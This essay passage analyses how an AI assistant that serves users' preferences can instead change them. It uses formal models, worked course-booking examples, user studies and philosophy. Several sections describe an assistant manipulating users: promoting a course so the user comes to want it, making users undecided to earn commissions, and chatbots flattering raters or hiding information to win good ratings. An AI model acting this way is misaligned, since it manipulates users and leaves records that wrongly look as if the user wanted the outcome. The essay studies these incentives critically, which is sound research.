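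An assistant that weights all options equally ignores what the user has said they want. The course they have just asked for counts no more than the one on repealed tax law. Maximizing options can also work against the user's goals, because pursuing almost any goal seriously closes off others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and will then have fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximized the family's options might hinder them.

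One possible compromise is for the assistant to pursue the user's stated goal without taking actions that reduce people's long-term power. Heitzig and Potham mention a constraint of this kind. Applied strictly, it could prevent the assistant from booking a non-refundable course that the user asked for, because the user could then reach fewer goals.

They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose there are ten courses, and the assistant can either enrol the user in Portuguese or buy a voucher for any one of three others. With equal weights of 0.1, the voucher scores 0.3 and Portuguese 0.1, so the assistant buys the voucher. Now suppose the user has asked for Portuguese, and the assistant gives it a weight of p and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Portuguese then scores p and the voucher (1 −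 p)/3. Enrolling is better once p is above 1/4, so even a weak sign of what the user wants can outweigh two extra options.

When ζ = 1, this weighted sum is the additive formula again, with probabilities the assistant has to estimate. Heitzig and Potham propose that the assistant should also be able to unlearn. A request in August might raise p to 0.9, and p could drift back towards 0.1 if the user said nothing more about it. How fast p should fall depends on how quickly this user's wants change, which the assistant would have to learn from the user.

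## When the assistant changes what the person will want

In the menu formula, the probability of each future taste is fixed. Kreps's diner may want steak or fish tomorrow, but neither the choice of restaurant nor the person who recommended it affects which one. This assumption is reasonable for booking a table, but less so for an assistant that talks to its user every day from August to October and decides which courses to mention.

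To allow for influence, write p(s | a) for the probability that the user will have taste s if the assistant takes action a:

value of a = Σₛ p(s | a) max U(x, s) − c(a), with the maximum taken over the options x in M(a)

The assistant can now raise the value by improving the menu or by changing what the user will want. Suppose the user will want course A with probability 0.9 and course B with probability 0.1, and a voucher for either course costs 0.05 more than enrolling in A. Suppose the assistant can also make the user certain to want A by sending them cheerful stories from former students, at a cost of 0.01.

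| Action | Value by the wants the user ends up with | Value by the wants they would have had |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol in A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Buy the voucher | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Promote A, then enrol in A | 0.99 | 0.89 |

An assistant that maximizes the formula promotes A. Once the user is certain to want A, the menus {A} and {A, B} are both worth 1, so closing off B appears to lose no value. The user won't complain in October, and the assistant's records will look as if the user had wanted A all along. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes the same incentive in recommender systems, which gain by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

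The assistant can also create a need for flexibility. If it earns a commission on vouchers, it gains by making the user undecided. Lowering the chance of wanting A from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the most the user should pay for the voucher from 0.1 to 0.5. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's aims end up in its users' preferences.

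Counting the options on a menu would remove both incentives, but only by ignoring what the user asks for.

### An invitation to tea

Not every change of this kind is manipulation. In an example from Amartya Sen, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest never wanted cocaine, but learned from the offer what sort of household they would be visiting.

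Suppose tea is worth 3 if the acquaintance is harmless and −5 if not, going home is worth 0, and the guest thinks there is a 5% chance of trouble. Accepting tea is then worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 5 = 2.6. If the acquaintance also offers cocaine, the guest is sure of trouble and goes home, which is worth 0. The longer menu therefore looks worse, contrary to Kreps's first axiom, even though nothing on it tempts the guest. The value drops from 2.6 to 0 because the guest learns something bad about the acquaintance, not because the extra option harms them. The offer actually helps them, since without it they would have stayed for a tea worth −5.

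A theorist could save the axiom by describing the options more fully, so that "tea with someone who has just offered me cocaine" is a different option from "tea". But then each option depends on the rest of the menu, so the theorist can no longer learn about an option by moving it from one menu to another.

Who makes the offer also matters. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) discusses preferences that depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. If a college catalogue lists a class on coping with redundancy, readers learn nothing about their own jobs. But if an assistant that can read a user's work email suddenly adds that class to their voucher, the user may start to worry, and by the evening may want statistics more than pottery. The user has learned something true if the assistant did see a warning in the email, but if it added the class at random,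 it has changed their wants by giving them a false impression.

### Measured changes in what people want

Researchers have recently measured how AI systems change their users' preferences, mostly in conversation. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human:

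| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the topics were assigned at random, the differences in how participants changed are good evidence that the conversations caused the changes. They are weaker evidence about behaviour, since participants only reported whom they would choose.

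Some of this change looks like learning. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes with the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. People who had asked for a human but got the AI came to rate its emotional support as highly as those who asked for the AI had rated it beforehand. They may have learned that it was better than they expected.

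Learning is a less convincing explanation when people want something more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday. On a 100-point scale, people initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the end the difference was 4 points. Yet people who had used the warmer versions ended up 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used the colder ones, and their psychological and social health was no better.

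An assistant that infers tastes from requests would record a growing desire for companionship and offer more of it, even as the companionship brought less pleasure each week. Ratings from users' first conversations don't solve the problem. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overstate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

An assistant can also change the value of options it doesn't provide. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), some participants sought advice from a flattering AI every other day for three weeks. The effect in the title matters for the menu formula because a user's menu can still include all their friends even if talking to them has become less satisfying.

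Users may not be able to report such changes. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* covers experiments with more than 2,500 people in which slanted writing suggestions changed their views on topics such as the death penalty. The participants didn't notice the shift, and warning them beforehand didn't prevent it. *Who's in Charge?* found no confirmed cases of AI distorting users' value judgements in real conversations, but its method could detect only cases where users recognized the harm themselves.

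In most of these studies, the system did not aim to change what people wanted. An assistant that gained from such changes could have larger effects.

### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

If the user's preferences can change, an assistant that tries to satisfy them needs to know which ones to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger.

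One way to study cases where the assistant changes what the person will want is to extend the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In the standard model, an action changes the state of the world and earns a reward from a fixed formula. In the extended model, an action can also change the person's *cognitive state* θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward formula, so the same event can earn a high reward under one θ and a low one under another.

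Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once they have convinced him, he rates each further one at +100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. No way of treating Bob is best by both ratings, which Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*. They point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, such as one where Bob is a reluctant pupil who comes to love reading. The mathematics alone therefore can't determine whether the system should change him.

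They compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system:

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's result, by the person's preferences at that moment | It can pay to change the person early and collect the reward later |
| Final reward | All results, by the person's last preferences | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves at the end |
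| Initial reward | All results, by the person's first preferences | It can lock the person in, or make their later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Each moment's result, by the preferences they would have had without the system | It gives up on helping them improve on those preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how preferences would have developed | It often allows only inaction |
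| Myopic reward | The next result only | Some influence pays off immediately, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | All results, by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose them, and the system can still push the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | An improvement on inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | It often allows only inaction |

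With real-time reward, the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it looks at least three steps ahead, because the total reward, −100 + 100 + 100, is positive. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come closest to this objective. They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

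An assistant that judges everything by the person's first preferences gains nothing by giving them new ones that are easier to satisfy. But it may have to change the person to give them what they first wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that maximizes initial reward urges him into it and keeps him there, even though he rates every day at −10. It will also keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one when it learns his preferences.

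The natural shifts objective handles the promotion of course A well because it uses the last column of the first table, where the voucher scores highest, at 0.95. But it would give an assistant no credit for helping a user get over a fear of mathematics that they would otherwise have kept. It also requires the assistant to estimate what the user would have wanted without its influence, which is hard after months of daily conversation.

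Designers can't solve the problem just by choosing how far ahead the system plans. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist takes too long to benefit a system that optimizes only for the next click, but such a system may show him clickbait, which gets a click immediately but loses his trust later. A system that plans further ahead can take that loss into account, but it can also benefit from slower forms of influence. For a simple class of models where the person can change once and never change back, Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward always leads to influence if the changed person gives higher average rewards and the system plans far enough ahead.

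The last objective, *ParetoUD*, is named for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". It first excludes any policy that would be worse than inaction under some reachable set of preferences. It then picks a remaining policy that can't be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another.

In the course example, ParetoUD can favour keeping options open. Suppose inaction leaves the user without a course, which is worth 0. Enrolling them in A costs 0.02, and the voucher costs 0.06. By the preferences of someone who wants B, enrolling in A is worth −0.02, so ParetoUD rules it out. With the voucher, the user has a 0.9 chance of taking A and a 0.1 chance of taking B. The voucher is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84 by the preferences of someone who wants A, and 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04 by those of someone who wants B. Both values are above 0, so ParetoUD allows the assistant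 to buy the voucher.

Suppose the user might also come to find all evening courses pointless. The voucher is worth −0.06 under those preferences, so the assistant must do nothing, however unlikely they are. Almost anything an assistant could buy would displease the user under some preferences they might develop.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They think AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so designers should regulate the influence. In their proposal, an assistant maximizes its best estimate of the user's well-being over time, subject to five conditions:

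- **Inner coherence.** It doesn't set the user's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values too much against each other.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The user, looking back at the end, doesn't regret the course of events too much.
- **Bounded influence.** The user's preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The user's factual errors, where they affect preferences, don't grow.
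- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the assistant is of the user's preferences, the more it favours keeping the user's options open.

The last condition is close to the idea behind the voucher, but Kanwal and Tran want the assistant to preserve the user's ability to form new beliefs and preferences as well as the options themselves. For example, a voucher for ten courses is of little use to someone if the assistant has talked them out of nine of those courses.

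They give no formula for this condition, though, and it has a loophole. The duty to keep options open weakens as the assistant grows more confident about what the user wants, and the assistant can gain that confidence by persuading the user. After the assistant promotes course A, its estimate that the user wants A is both confident and correct.

The limit on influence therefore has to be the main safeguard against the assistant changing what the user will want. Its formula measures the distance, at each moment, between the user's *average* preferences under the assistant and under the baseline. Suppose a user would be equally likely to want A or B if left alone. An assistant tosses a coin in August and talks the user into whichever course comes up. The average is still half A and half B, so the measured influence is zero, although the assistant has decided what the user will want. Comparing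 the whole distributions of preferences doesn't help, because those are the same too. To detect the influence, the assistant would have to compare what this particular user wants with what the same user would have wanted without it.

The other conditions don't solve the problem. Reflective endorsement uses the user's preferences at the end, after the assistant has influenced them, so it has the same weakness as final reward. Epistemic integrity forbids making errors worse, but an assistant that never mentions the course on book restoration still meets that condition. Kanwal and Tran don't set tolerances for any of the conditions. They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline works for preventing manipulation but not for cases such as addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may be the worse choice.

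The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* points out that a strict limit can also stop people changing their minds when they want to. It describes DeliberationBench, a benchmark that compares an AI system's effect on people's political views with the effect of organized public deliberation. This is a test of the way views change rather than how far or in which direction. For courses, a comparable standard might be an open day where every tutor gets ten minutes. If the assistant's users drift towards A much more than visitors to the open day do, something other than the merits of A may be influencing them.

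### Whose later wants deserve room

Philosophers came to these questions by studying decisions that change the person who makes them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives her examples of eating durian, a strong-smelling fruit, and having a child. People who have never eaten durian can't tell from descriptions what it will taste like to them or how much they will value it. Having a child both teaches people something in this way and changes their deepest preferences.

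Both kinds of change are a problem for the menu formula. It needs a value U(x, s) for being a parent, which Paul thinks a person can't work out by imagining parenthood. Richard Pettigrew and others have replied that people can treat their own utilities as uncertain and use evidence about how others fared. This is in effect Kreps's formula with probabilities taken from statistics. Paul worries that someone who decides this way bases an intimate choice on data about strangers. She suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become.

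If Paul is right, people can't learn what they need to know by keeping the choice open, because someone who delays parenthood for five years still hasn't been a parent. They also can't safely decide by asking which later self will be satisfied, since they might be glad of their choice either way. A later want deserves room even if the person couldn't have imagined it earlier, but their later approval doesn't show that the choice was right. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that such changes can also build up gradually. A person may then never face a moment when they could decide whether to change. Gradual change also describes a month of daily conversations better than a single large decision does.

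Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) argues that a person should rank their choices by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose a user values statistics at 10 and pottery at 4 in August, but will value them at 2 and 8 in October. If the October self has weight w and the August self has weight 1 − w, statistics scores 10 − 8w and pottery 4 + 4w, so pottery ranks higher when w is above one half. Sugden's criterion, by contrast, lets the October self decide alone.

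The average requires putting the two selves' wants on a common scale, which choices between menus don't supply. It also assumes that someone can say how much each self should count. Pettigrew considers giving more weight to future selves who are closely connected to the present one, and some weight to past selves who made sacrifices. On this view, a later want deserves room but must be weighed against the wants of other selves, and an ambition that someone spent years on still counts for something after they stop feeling it.

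Pettigrew's theory is for people making their own decisions, and an assistant that maximized the average could exploit it by changing what the user values. If the assistant made the October self value statistics at 20, statistics would score 10 + 10w, and every increase in w would make the promotion look better. Giving less weight to selves unlike the present one would reduce the gain from changing the user, but it would equally reduce the weight given to a future self who had changed a great deal through their own reflection.

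Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) concerns people whose wants have barely formed. He argues that children have some rights "in trust". A child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate the right to choose one by closing off the options before the child grows up. In one of his cases, Amish parents wanted to end their children's schooling at about fourteen, which would prepare the children for life in a farming community but make most other occupations hard to enter.

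Unlike the value that the menu formula gives to open options, Feinberg's right doesn't disappear if the parents succeed in raising a child who never wants to leave. The child's later contentment can't justify closing the options, because the upbringing that closed them also produced the contentment. Of the three philosophers, Feinberg gives the clearest reason to protect wants that a person could have developed but didn't.

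No parent can keep every future open, however. Years of violin practice make one career possible but leave less time to prepare for others, and a child who tries everything for a month may become good at nothing. Feinberg also saw a circularity in his own view. Parents are supposed to leave room for the person the child will become, but their decisions help determine who that is. He answered that children have their own inclinations from early on, and that these should play a growing part in shaping who they become. A tutoring assistant that followed this approach would notice which subjects a ten-year-old returns to without prompting, and keep teaching enough of the others for the child to change direction later.
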